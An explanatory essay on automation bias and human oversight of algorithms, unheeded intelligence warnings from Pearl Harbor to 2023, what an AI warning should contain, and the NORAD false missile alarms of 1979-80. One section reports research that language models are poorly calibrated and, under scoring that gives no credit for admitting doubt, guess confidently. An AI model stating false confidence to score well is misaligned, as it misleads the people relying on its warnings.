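The usual advice is for reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. Everyone in the aircraft studies did this, so those studies can't show how much it helps. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since people still switched from right answers to wrong ones.

Hiding the machine's result from reviewers is also hard with alerts, because a reviewer who receives only flagged cases knows that the machine flagged them. To hide this, the organization would have to mix in unflagged cases. If the company with 10,018 flagged conversations added one unflagged conversation for each, and each conversation took three minutes to read, the work would rise from about 500 hours to 1,000. The extra reading would almost never uncover a missed threat, because the software had missed only two in ten million conversations.

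Experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another experiment in which accountability did reduce automation bias. Telling reviewers that they are accountable takes almost no time, but if it works, they will spend more time checking.

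When pilots in the study described their decisions, they often "remembered" evidence that they had expected to see but that had not been there. Reviewers may sincerely misremember too, so an organization should keep a log of what they open if it wants to know whether they looked at the evidence when it investigates an error.

The Allegheny study supports showing reviewers the raw evidence instead of a score, but it did not compare groups with and without the evidence. Reading the evidence takes seconds for a photograph but could take an hour for a patient's full record. An explanation from the machine is quicker to read but may do harm. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the software had displayed its inputs, the screeners might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records. Kahn and colleagues cite research that supports designs that make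 people verify the output independently, and that suggests oversimplified or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Another option is to plant test cases, such as a false alarm that a careful reviewer would reject or a real danger with no alert. Airport security does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of bags. Lyell and Coiera's finding gives some reason to expect a benefit, since reviewers who sometimes catch a machine's errors will see it as less reliable. Planted threats also give reviewers more to find. Only about two in 1,000 flagged conversations contain a real threat, and adding 20 planted ones would raise the share containing a threat, real or planted, from 0.18% to about 2%.

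At three minutes each, those 20 cases would take an hour. They would also give a rough measure of the reviewer's performance. Someone who misses two of the 20 could have a true miss rate from about 1% to 32%, so it takes many months of tests to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. Somebody also has to remove the planted cases before they reach the police.

A second reviewer is the most expensive remedy because it doubles the staff time. Two independent reviewers who each followed wrong advice 18% of the time, as the public did in the aircraft study, would both follow it about 3% of the time. But reviewers who look at the same picture are not independent. Two officers comparing photographs might both have thought that Lipps looked like the suspect. Having one of them find out where she was on the day of the fraud would have been more useful.

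All five remedies could also make people reject more true alerts. According to Medical Economics, in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, people overrode advice from software even after learning that it was more accurate than they were. Highly trained experts did this the most. An organization should therefore count the true alerts its reviewers reject as well as the false ones they accept.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

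The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override them and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on them. When a high-risk system is used for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

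The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published a law that delays the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The obligations for the group that includes biometric identification now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

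The awareness requirement is a weak protection, judging by the physicians who had just completed a course on evaluating AI output. Requiring two separate confirmations could help more if the second person doesn't see the first one's verdict and looks at something other than the same two photographs. Article 14 requires the checks to be separate but does not require different evidence. Because of the waiver, the rule may also not apply to the police, whose mistakes can put people in jail.

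Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that such policies can do harm. Green found that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as noticing when the algorithm is wrong. The promise of human oversight therefore gives false reassurance. It makes a faulty or controversial algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and if something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human overseer. Lipps's case fits this pattern. She spent five months in jail, and the software's maker could point to its statement that trained police must corroborate every result.

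Green proposes overseeing the agency that uses the algorithm, but doesn't conclude that governments should remove the human. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft AI Act, similarly recommends using human monitors only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

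The Allegheny study, published before Green's article, is the best evidence that the first flaw is not universal. Experienced screeners who had their own evidence corrected some of the software's mistakes, and removing the screeners would have left children at risk. But the study also supports Green's demand for evidence, because a rule requiring "a human in the loop" would not guarantee the conditions that produced this result.

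Others would keep the legal duty and make it stricter. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* opposed a British proposal to remove Article 22 of the data-protection rules, which restricts decisions made by software alone. It argued that Article 22, properly defined, should also ban decisions in which an official merely rubber-stamps a computer's score. This would address Green's second flaw if regulators could tell rubber-stamping from real review. They can't do so from the override rate alone, because an official who never overrides a score may be careless or may have a very accurate machine. An agency could distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether officials catch them. It could run this test before adopting the system, which is when Green wants to see the evidence.

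## Why correct warnings are not believed

Sometimes a correct warning reaches somebody with the power to act, and that person does nothing. Reviewers who defer to a machine make the opposite mistake and act on warnings they should have rejected. Intelligence agencies have studied unheeded warnings for decades because some of their worst surprises were attacks that somebody had seen coming.

### Pearl Harbor

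On December 7, 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 people. The attack succeeded even though American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) explains why the messages didn't help. Several government agencies each held some of the evidence, but nobody at the centre combined it. Many other signs pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some of the reports, and secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them.

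Wohlstetter called the true signs signals and the misleading ones noise. Much of the noise was accurate, since Japan did advance southward within hours of the raid, but it misled anyone trying to protect Hawaii. That morning, two radar operators on Oahu reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer who took the call knew that American bombers were due, so he told them not to worry. His explanation was reasonable, and he had no particular reason to look for another. The book's foreword describes the underlying danger as "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely."

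### Israel in 1973

Noise explains less about Israel's failure to anticipate the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur. Israel had a small standing army and needed early warning to call up its reserves. Its Military Intelligence was sure that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Agranat Commission (1974), which investigated the failure, called this belief "the conception". *Golda Meir* (Shai, 2020) describes a second belief, that Israel's army deterred both countries. The conception had been based on good information, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had since decided on a smaller war. He planned to seize a strip of the Sinai Peninsula under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, so he didn't need a stronger air force.

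Two earlier warnings had not been followed by war. In November 1972, sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance of Egypt trying to cross the Suez Canal at "close to zero", according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, and Sadat dropped the plan. The following spring, reports indicated an attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, put the army on a costly alert called Blue-White, which lasted for months. Zeira again said there would be no war, and there was none.

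According to QOSHE's *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira’s successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm, and afterwards both Dayan and Elazar were reluctant to challenge him. Elazar complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The cry-wolf effect usually means listeners stop responding to warnings, but here it also weakened Elazar's position because he had raised the alarm.

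Israel learned only after the war that Sadat had intended to attack in May. According to Ben-Yishai in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, Syria's president had asked for a delay because he wanted more Soviet tanks first. So Zeira was right that there would be no war in May, but for the wrong reasons.

In September 1973, Israel received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources. King Hussein of Jordan also flew in secretly to see Prime Minister Golda Meir, although Brookings' *Enigma* notes that what he told her is still disputed. Egypt then announced a military exercise for October 1 to 7, which provided an innocent explanation for the convoys arriving at the canal every night.

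The exercise couldn't explain why Soviet planes began to fly the families of Soviet advisers out of Egypt and Syria on the night of October 4. In minutes quoted by Ynetnews, Zeira gave three possible reasons: the Soviets feared an Israeli attack, they feared an attack by Egypt and Syria, or they had fallen out with their allies. He still concluded that the likelihood of an Egyptian and Syrian attack was "low and even lower than low". Five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in his research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the division's estimate didn't know that.

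Two other things reassured the leaders, but neither was good evidence. Meir and Dayan trusted secret listening devices in Egypt to reveal any preparations for war. They did not know that the devices were off, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Egypt had found one, and officials feared losing the rest. American intelligence agreed that the troops at the borders were there for defence. But the CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, so its agreement added little evidence.

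On October 5 the army put its regular forces on the highest alert but did not call up the reserves. That night in London, Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Sadat who spied for the Mossad, told its chief that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. The news reached Meir at 3:50 in the morning. At a meeting soon after eight, Elazar wanted to call up far more reserves than Dayan did. *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (Israel State Archives, 2014) reports that Meir sided with Elazar because she wanted Israel to be in the best possible position if war came. The attack began at two in the afternoon, four hours earlier than the leaders expected. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

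The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Analysts held on to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised the army, without grounds, enough warning to call up the reserves in an orderly way, and the army had built its defence plans on that promise. And when reports of war preparations arrived, the analysts explained them away as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria. The commission also criticized the system that gave the government only one intelligence estimate. It recommended removing Zeira, his head of research and Elazar. It held that Dayan had acted reasonably on his advisers' assessment, and it praised Meir's decision that morning, but public anger still brought down her government.

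Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, argues that the commission relied partly on hindsight, dwelling on the signs that turned out to be true and giving too little weight to the many that pointed the other way. Egypt and Syria had planted some of the false signs, such as a newspaper story about neglected Soviet equipment at the canal. This is a fair objection to blaming the analysts, but it doesn't excuse the failure to call up the reserves. The commission found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and a large one by Friday morning, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. That judgment depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and would hold even if "low probability" had been a sensible estimate.

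### Alarms that prevent the attack

Marwan also suggested a way to stop the war. According to the telegram in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, he thought news reports of the plan might persuade Egypt's commanders that they had lost the advantage of surprise. The Mossad's chief proposed publicizing the plan, but Israel didn't try it. Gross points out in *‘Odds of war lower than low’* that nobody can know whether it would have worked.

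Shlaim describes a paradox in which a warning makes the attacker call off the attack, which falsifies the prediction and discredits the people who gave it. If Marwan's warning had prevented the attack of October 6, 1973, it would have looked like the third false alarm in a year.

A warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm, which distorts an agency's record. Suppose the agency issues 20 warnings, ten of them about real plans, and the attackers abandon six of the ten because the warnings have removed the element of surprise. Only four attacks take place, so 20% of the warnings appear correct when 50% were. If the agency responds by raising its threshold for issuing warnings, it may stop issuing the ones that do the most good. Hospitals have the same problem when a sepsis alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes seriously ill.

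Forecasters who were wrong can also use the paradox as an excuse. A quiet day can follow either a successful warning or a baseless one, so claiming success requires separate evidence that somebody had planned an attack. For Blue-White, that evidence emerged after the war. It showed that the plan had been real, but that Syria's request, not Israel's alert, caused the delay. Until such evidence emerges, it is more accurate to record a warning as "unresolved".

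### Does every cure bring more false alarms?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that reorganizing intelligence agencies cannot prevent failures like these, because the evidence is ambiguous and leaders often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Most proposed cures either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. For example, an agency that tries harder not to miss an attack will raise more false alarms, which will make people less willing to believe the next warning.

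In a footnote, Betts recalls a researcher at the British Foreign Office who supposedly served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice". He would have been right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts would have been useless in the two years when war came. In another footnote, Betts compares the 1973 war with the 1974 Cyprus crisis. In 1973, the mistake was to trust finished analysis over raw reports. In 1974, American leaders paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis, so a rule that would have helped in one crisis would have done harm in the other.

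Betts is right that cures bring more false alarms when they change only how readily people raise an alarm. Telling analysts to assume the worst lowers the threshold for a warning without adding evidence, so they catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms. Other cures add evidence. Switching on the listening devices, or telling Meir that five of the six analysts disagreed with the official estimate, could have made a true warning more convincing without making false ones more common. These cures have drawbacks too. Egypt might have found another device, and leaders who hear every disagreement have less time for everything else. The claim that every cure brings more false alarms is therefore wrong, though it may still be true that every cure has some drawback.

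More false alarms may also be worth accepting. Suppose that calling up the reserves would have averted harm 50 times as great as its cost. By the cost rule, Israel should have done so whenever the probability of war was above 1/51, or about 2%, and "low probability" could easily have meant 5%. False alarms can also have benefits. During Blue-White the reserves trained, and the army formed new armoured units and stocked up on ammunition. Ben-Yishai credits this with getting reserve units to the front in October within hours instead of days. However, a country that mobilizes at 2% could do so dozens of times for each real war, and people would stop believing the alarm.

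### Four remedies and their record

**Fixed words for probability.** "Lower than low" could mean 10% or 0.1%. In 1951, an official American estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, an intelligence official, had meant about 65%, but the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase gave him figures from 20% to 80%. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) proposed giving each phrase a range of numbers. ICD 203, the current American directive on intelligence analysis, uses seven ranges, including "almost no chance" (1–5%), "very unlikely" (5–20%), "likely" (55–80%) and "almost certain" (95–99%).

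A fixed scale helps only readers who know it, so printing the number beside the word is safer. The scale is also coarse at the low probabilities that matter most for disasters. If acting is justified at 2% or above, "almost no chance" covers probabilities on both sides of that threshold. A scale also can't improve a bad estimate, and Zeira would presumably have chosen the lowest step.

After the Agranat report, Israeli Military Intelligence set up a unit to challenge its own assessments, often called the Devil's Advocate. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the unit's head warned four times in the three weeks before October 7, 2023, that Hamas, which ruled Gaza, could soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings went to all senior decision-makers, but the attack still took Israel by surprise. Bar (2024), in *7 October*,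 writes that the army had cut the unit's size and its commander's rank, and that the unit had lost its relevance. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* says it had only a handful of staff.

Low rank is probably only part of the explanation. If a unit's job is to object to every estimate, its objection carries no information, because it would object whether the estimate was right or wrong. Even a more selective unit needs a record of how often its warnings were correct. We know about the four warnings in 2023 because the attack came, but nobody has published a count of the unit's false warnings. Shlaim passes on a proposal by Joseph de Rivera that fits these problems better. The dissenting group would consist of competent people whom the leaders trust, and it could make the leaders state the assumptions behind their policy and show that they have understood the group's case. The dissenters'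 arguments would then matter more than the fact that they disagree.

Unofficial dissenters were not believed either. A sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence, known as "V", warned senior officers by email that Hamas was about to carry out a plan of attack. A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," according to the Institute for Defense Analyses. Military Intelligence later found that officers had interpreted Hamas's unusual activity on the night before the attack as an exercise or as preparation for an Israeli move, according to Israel Hayom (2026). Their predecessors had given almost the same two explanations for the Egyptian and Syrian forces in 1973.

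Before any crisis, analysts can agree on a list of signs that would show an attack is coming. Cynthia Grabo did this kind of work for American intelligence for decades and described the field in *Warning Intelligence*. A list makes it harder to explain signs away one at a time. But Israeli analysts had compiled a long list of warning signs on October 5, and the official estimate did not change.

The best indicators are signs that would not appear if the innocent explanation were true. Suppose the chance of war is 2% before any signs appear. Troops mass at the border before every war but also in 80% of exercises, so seeing them multiplies the odds of war by only 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the probability rises to 2.5%. Suppose also that Soviet families leave before half of all wars but during only 1% of exercises. Their departure multiplies the odds by 50, and the probability rises from 2.5% to 56%.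 These figures are invented, but they show why one sign that doesn't fit an exercise can matter more than ten that do. A list of indicators should also name the action each one triggers. If Israel had agreed in the summer that a Soviet evacuation meant calling up the reserves, Zeira would have had to argue for an exception.

**Warning as persuasion.** *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Whether it succeeds depends on the evidence, who gives the warning, how they put it and what the recipient already believes. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) similarly argues that in October 2023, leaders' worldviews and political priorities determined which warnings they challenged or ignored. Marwan's warning fits this account, because Israel's leaders trusted him and he gave them a date and a detailed plan.

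The evidence for teaching people to present warnings better comes mainly from case studies. Better presentation will help mistaken warnings as much as correct ones, unless the recipient can check what they are told. Zeira, for example, was persuasive but wrong. The danger is greater with language models, which can write a convincing case for almost anything.

### What a good warning contains

The failures above suggest six things that an AI warning should contain. Marwan's warning had most of them. The table compares it with an invented AI warning about a hospital patient.

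| | Marwan's warning | An AI warning about a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Egypt and Syria will attack on October 6, towards evening | The patient in bed 12 may be developing sepsis |
| Raw evidence | Egyptian warships have gone to Tobruk, and airliners have flown empty to Benghazi | Temperature 38.9°C, pulse 118 and falling blood pressure since 2 p.m., with the readings attached |
| Probability | 99%, by the source's own estimate | 15%, because 30 of the last 200 such alerts on this ward were sepsis |
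| Best innocent explanation | An exercise, but the source says it will turn into war | Surgery yesterday, though this would not explain the falling blood pressure |
| What would settle it | Not stated | A doctor's examination and blood tests, with the first result in an hour |
| Time left | Less than a day | Three hours to give antibiotics if infection still seems likely |

A warning should make a claim specific enough to turn out wrong. "Tension is rising" is too vague to be proved false, and it gives nobody a reason to act. Raw evidence lets the recipient check the claim without relying on the system's summary. Israel, for example, could have looked for the warships in Tobruk. The phrase "low probability" gave Meir nothing to check and hid the analysts' disagreement. A numerical probability lets the recipient judge whether the danger is above the threshold for acting.

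It is better for a warning to name the innocent explanation and point out what it fails to account for. This may seem risky, since both Israeli failures began with an innocent explanation, but people will think of one anyway, as the officer at Pearl Harbor did.

If a warning includes what evidence would settle the matter, its recipients can look for that evidence instead of arguing about whether to believe the warning. If it also includes an estimate of the time left, they can tell whether they have time to look. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2015) models the analyst's choice between warning now and waiting for more evidence. The right choice depends partly on how fast the crisis is moving and on the decision-maker's preferences. Estimates of the time left can be wrong, as one was by four hours in 1973, so they should err on the early side.

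All this has to fit on one screen, because a warning that takes an hour to read adds to the burden on people who already have too much to read. The system can link to the full evidence and keep the warning to six lines.

### Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

The probability is the hardest of the six to supply. A language model will give one if asked, but it often doesn't match how frequently the model is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of very hard academic questions, asked models for their confidence along with each answer. GPT-4o got about 3% of the questions right and had a calibration error of about 90 percentage points, which means it was almost certain of answers that were nearly all wrong. This is close to a worst case, because models have improved a lot since then and the questions were chosen because models failed them.

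More recent results are better but still uneven. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the same model can be underconfident on one task and overconfident on another, so an organization can't apply the same correction to a model's confidence on every task. Models also tend to give round numbers, which makes it hard to tell a 2% danger from a 0.2% one.

Part of the problem may be how developers grade models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a mistake. For example, if the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. This scoring rewards a model for knowing how sure it is.

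Until stated confidence is reliable, the probability in a warning should come from counting how many past alerts were true. In the hospital example, 30 true alerts out of 200 give 15%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 21%. The hospital should repeat the count after each new version of the model. Nobody can count like this for wars or other very rare disasters, so warnings about them should present the probability as a judgment and explain the basis for it.

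ICD 203 separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, and does not allow both in one sentence. "A 15% chance of sepsis, based on 200 earlier alerts" and "a 15% chance, based on the model's own guess" should lead to different amounts of checking. The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods and to separate evidence from assumptions. For a product drafted by a language model, that would mean a label naming the model, the parts it wrote and the raw reports it used. Without that label, a reader could mistake the model's summary for another source, much as Israel's leaders could have mistaken the CIA's agreement for a second opinion.

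## Escalating in stages: the missile-warning conferences

In October 1973, Israel's decision to call up its reserves, its most expensive precaution, depended on an estimate of whether war was likely. The American missile-warning system of the same decade divided the response into stages, so officers could take the first precautions before anyone knew whether a warning was true. These officers dealt with false signs of an attack every day, but two failures inside the system itself, in 1979 and 1980, tested the stages much harder.

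### Three conferences

Four command posts watched for an attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether a threat was real. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The other two were the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. When the data were ambiguous, the posts held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the failures, describes three levels of conference.

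| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | Held from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Comparing the data and judging whether there was a threat | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers too, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Working out the nature of the threat and ordering first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
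| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | Deciding how to respond | 0 |

The duty officers therefore held about seven display conferences a day. Most of the routine ones began when a sensor picked up something that resembled a missile launch, and others began when staff moved or adjusted a sensor. The threshold was deliberately low because the satellites had to catch every launch. About one conference in 26 concerned a possible threat to North America, and there was one threat assessment for every 37 of those.

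The duty officers had some freedom to decide what to pass upwards. At four in the morning on October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon reported with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, about the emergency call. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started another kind of emergency call, code-named NUCFLASH, to bring in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

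Hart and Goldwater attributed this alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation made a falling object look less probable. Odom also doubted that following the rule would have helped, because the president could have been on the line at once but would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made." Escalation passes a warning to someone with more authority, who may know no more than the duty officer.

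### Satellites and radars

The system used satellites to detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, then ground radars to track the missile itself. Other things on the Earth's surface and in the atmosphere can give off a similar glow, but they won't usually show up on radar as an incoming object. The radars are a useful check on the satellites because the two kinds of sensor tend to make different mistakes.

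The sensors also had to report in the right order. After a real launch, the satellites would react first. Coastal radars would pick up submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and radars in the far north would pick up intercontinental missiles a few minutes later. Another radar system, PARCS, would see the missiles only near the end of their roughly half-hour flight. In June 1978, PARCS reported a threat, and the Pentagon called the third threat assessment conference of that year. According to *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), an attack looked very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was one of the last systems in the sequence. NORAD found a computer mistake, and the call ended after seven minutes.

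The satellites and the coastal radars sent their data straight to all four command posts. NORAD's computers also processed the data and sent the results to the other three posts, so officers there could compare these results with the sensor data. This comparison exposed the error in both failures that followed.

### Test data in the live system, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. The attack was a simulation that had somehow entered the live warning system.

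Travaglini (2023) gives a step-by-step account in *Epic Incidents of History*. Officers preparing for a test later that day tried to load a tape whose data was labeled as a test. The connection failed, so they tried a second tape without the label. Again the device seemed not to be connected. Then a circuit carrying real satellite data faltered, and the device ended up connected to a backup line. The last real message had been number 001 and the simulation began with 002, so the numbering looked normal, and the system reported 1,400 missiles.

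This account may well be right, but NORAD couldn't reproduce the failure in four months of tests. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion.

A threat assessment conference began within about a minute. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the events to Carter in a memo attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but neither the satellites nor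 the radars, which were working normally, had detected any. Brown wrote that the officers had conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

Brown also told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes instead that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but Wright gives no source for the claim. Bomber crews did go to their planes in June 1980, so later retellings may have combined the two incidents.

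### A faulty chip, June 1980

At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a screen at SAC showed two missiles coming from submarines. Within seconds the number jumped to 200. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, where nobody saw any missiles. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its alert crews to board their bombers and tanker planes and start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

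The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timing of what followed. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards, that screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

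By then every command post believed that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater found that the officers had reached this conclusion within minutes, based on three observations:

1. None of the satellites or radars had detected a missile.
2. The displays did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce.
3. Different command posts were seeing different attacks.

The Pentagon's duty officer still escalated to a threat assessment conference, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening it automatically triggered other actions. In Hawaii, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat, but the plane took off anyway and stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post near Washington had taxied into position earlier, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski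 (1980) sent to Brown, but the senior watch officer at the Pentagon held it there. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood down a minute later.

Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent those posts a message to show that the lines were working, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip had been replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's own screens got their information by another route, so its officers never saw the false numbers.

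NORAD installed a program to catch the error and ran the system in the same configuration as before, hoping the fault would recur. It did on June 6. The program failed to stop the false data, and SAC's crews started their engines again. The numbers on the screens were as alarming as they had been three days earlier, but the response was smaller because of that experience. This time the officers dealt with the alarm in a display conference, and SAC stood down after 17 minutes. The president's airborne command post did not move, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

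### Why the bomber crews started their engines

Starting the engines was a reasonable response to a warning that was probably false. A missile from a nearby submarine might land within 10 to 15 minutes, and bombers still on the ground would be lost, while a false alarm would waste only some fuel and a little of the crews' time. Because the possible losses were so unequal, starting the engines was worthwhile even when the chance of an attack was very small. SAC's commander could order it without asking anyone, and SAC did so even when it knew the data were ambiguous.

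Starting the engines also didn't bring the bomber crews much closer to dropping a bomb. Hart and Goldwater stress that senior civilian and military leaders controlled the many further steps required. The crews could shut the engines down again, as they did on June 3 and June 6.

The step was riskier than it looked from Nebraska, because Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and start preparing their own, which the Americans would then see in turn. When reporters asked about this kind of chain reaction after the June alarms, a Pentagon official would not rule it out and said only, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do." The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter about the November alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger." The American reply called parts of his message "inaccurate and unacceptable."

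A step is fully reversible only if other people don't react to it before someone calls it off. A school that locks its doors because a camera has reported a gun, for example, can unlock them a minute later, but by then parents may be driving there.

### Repairs

The most useful repairs let people see what the machine was sending, and stopped an ordinary message from looking like an attack. Hart and Goldwater list several:

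- NORAD put up a display of what it was sending to the other command posts. Until then its officers had no way of knowing.
- The message that tested the lines now reported only whether the lines worked, and no longer had a space for the number of missiles.
- An alarm went off at NORAD whenever the system sent out a message with missiles in it.
- New software compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
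- SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews at any sign of an attack, but now, under most conditions, first had to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' own.

The last change gives up a little time to avoid some false alarms. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, July 1980), a NORAD talking paper, appears to describe a stricter version, in which SAC would wait until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. The command posts also kept a voice line open between them, so that an officer could tell the others that a display was wrong.

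NORAD also got a separate computer centre for tests. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarms, the approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18.

The investigators disagreed about the deeper cause. Hart and Goldwater complained that the military had to buy its warning computers under the same rules as its payroll computers, so the computers were obsolete before they were in use. GAO, Congress's auditor, examined this complaint in *NORAD's Missile Warning System*. It attributed the problems mainly to poor planning and management, and to forcing NORAD's needs to fit one type of computer, rather than to the purchasing rules. Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, wanted outsiders to investigate because the Joint Chiefs of Staff and SAC "cannot be left to review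 the problems alone."

In 1985 the GAO found that NORAD had addressed the problems behind the earlier false reports, but that new false reports kept occurring. Brown had warned Carter in July 1980 that some unrelated malfunction might cause another false alarm. In the same memo he mentioned that NORAD couldn't get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside that remark.

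### Did people correct the machine?

Hart and Goldwater found the June alarms reassuring. The machines had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and prevented anything irrevocable, so "in a real sense the total system worked properly." Brown drew the same conclusion about November.

A later National Security Archive headline seems to contradict this. It states that on November 9, 1979, eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway". If so, the officers responsible for judging the warning got it wrong when, according to Brown, everybody knew it was false.

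Several other accounts support Brown. The Department of State (1979) told America's allies that all the commands had recognized the data as false in less than six minutes. NORAD officers told Hart in December 1979 that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm. These accounts are not independent, since they all come from the military or repeat its reports. The cable to the allies also contained at least one error, attributing the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert that had never happened.

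The officers' actions are better evidence. If NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way, the next step would have been a missile attack conference with the president, and nobody called one. The headline is probably missing the word "no". That would mean NORAD formally ruled out an attack after roughly eight minutes, a little later than Brown's figure.

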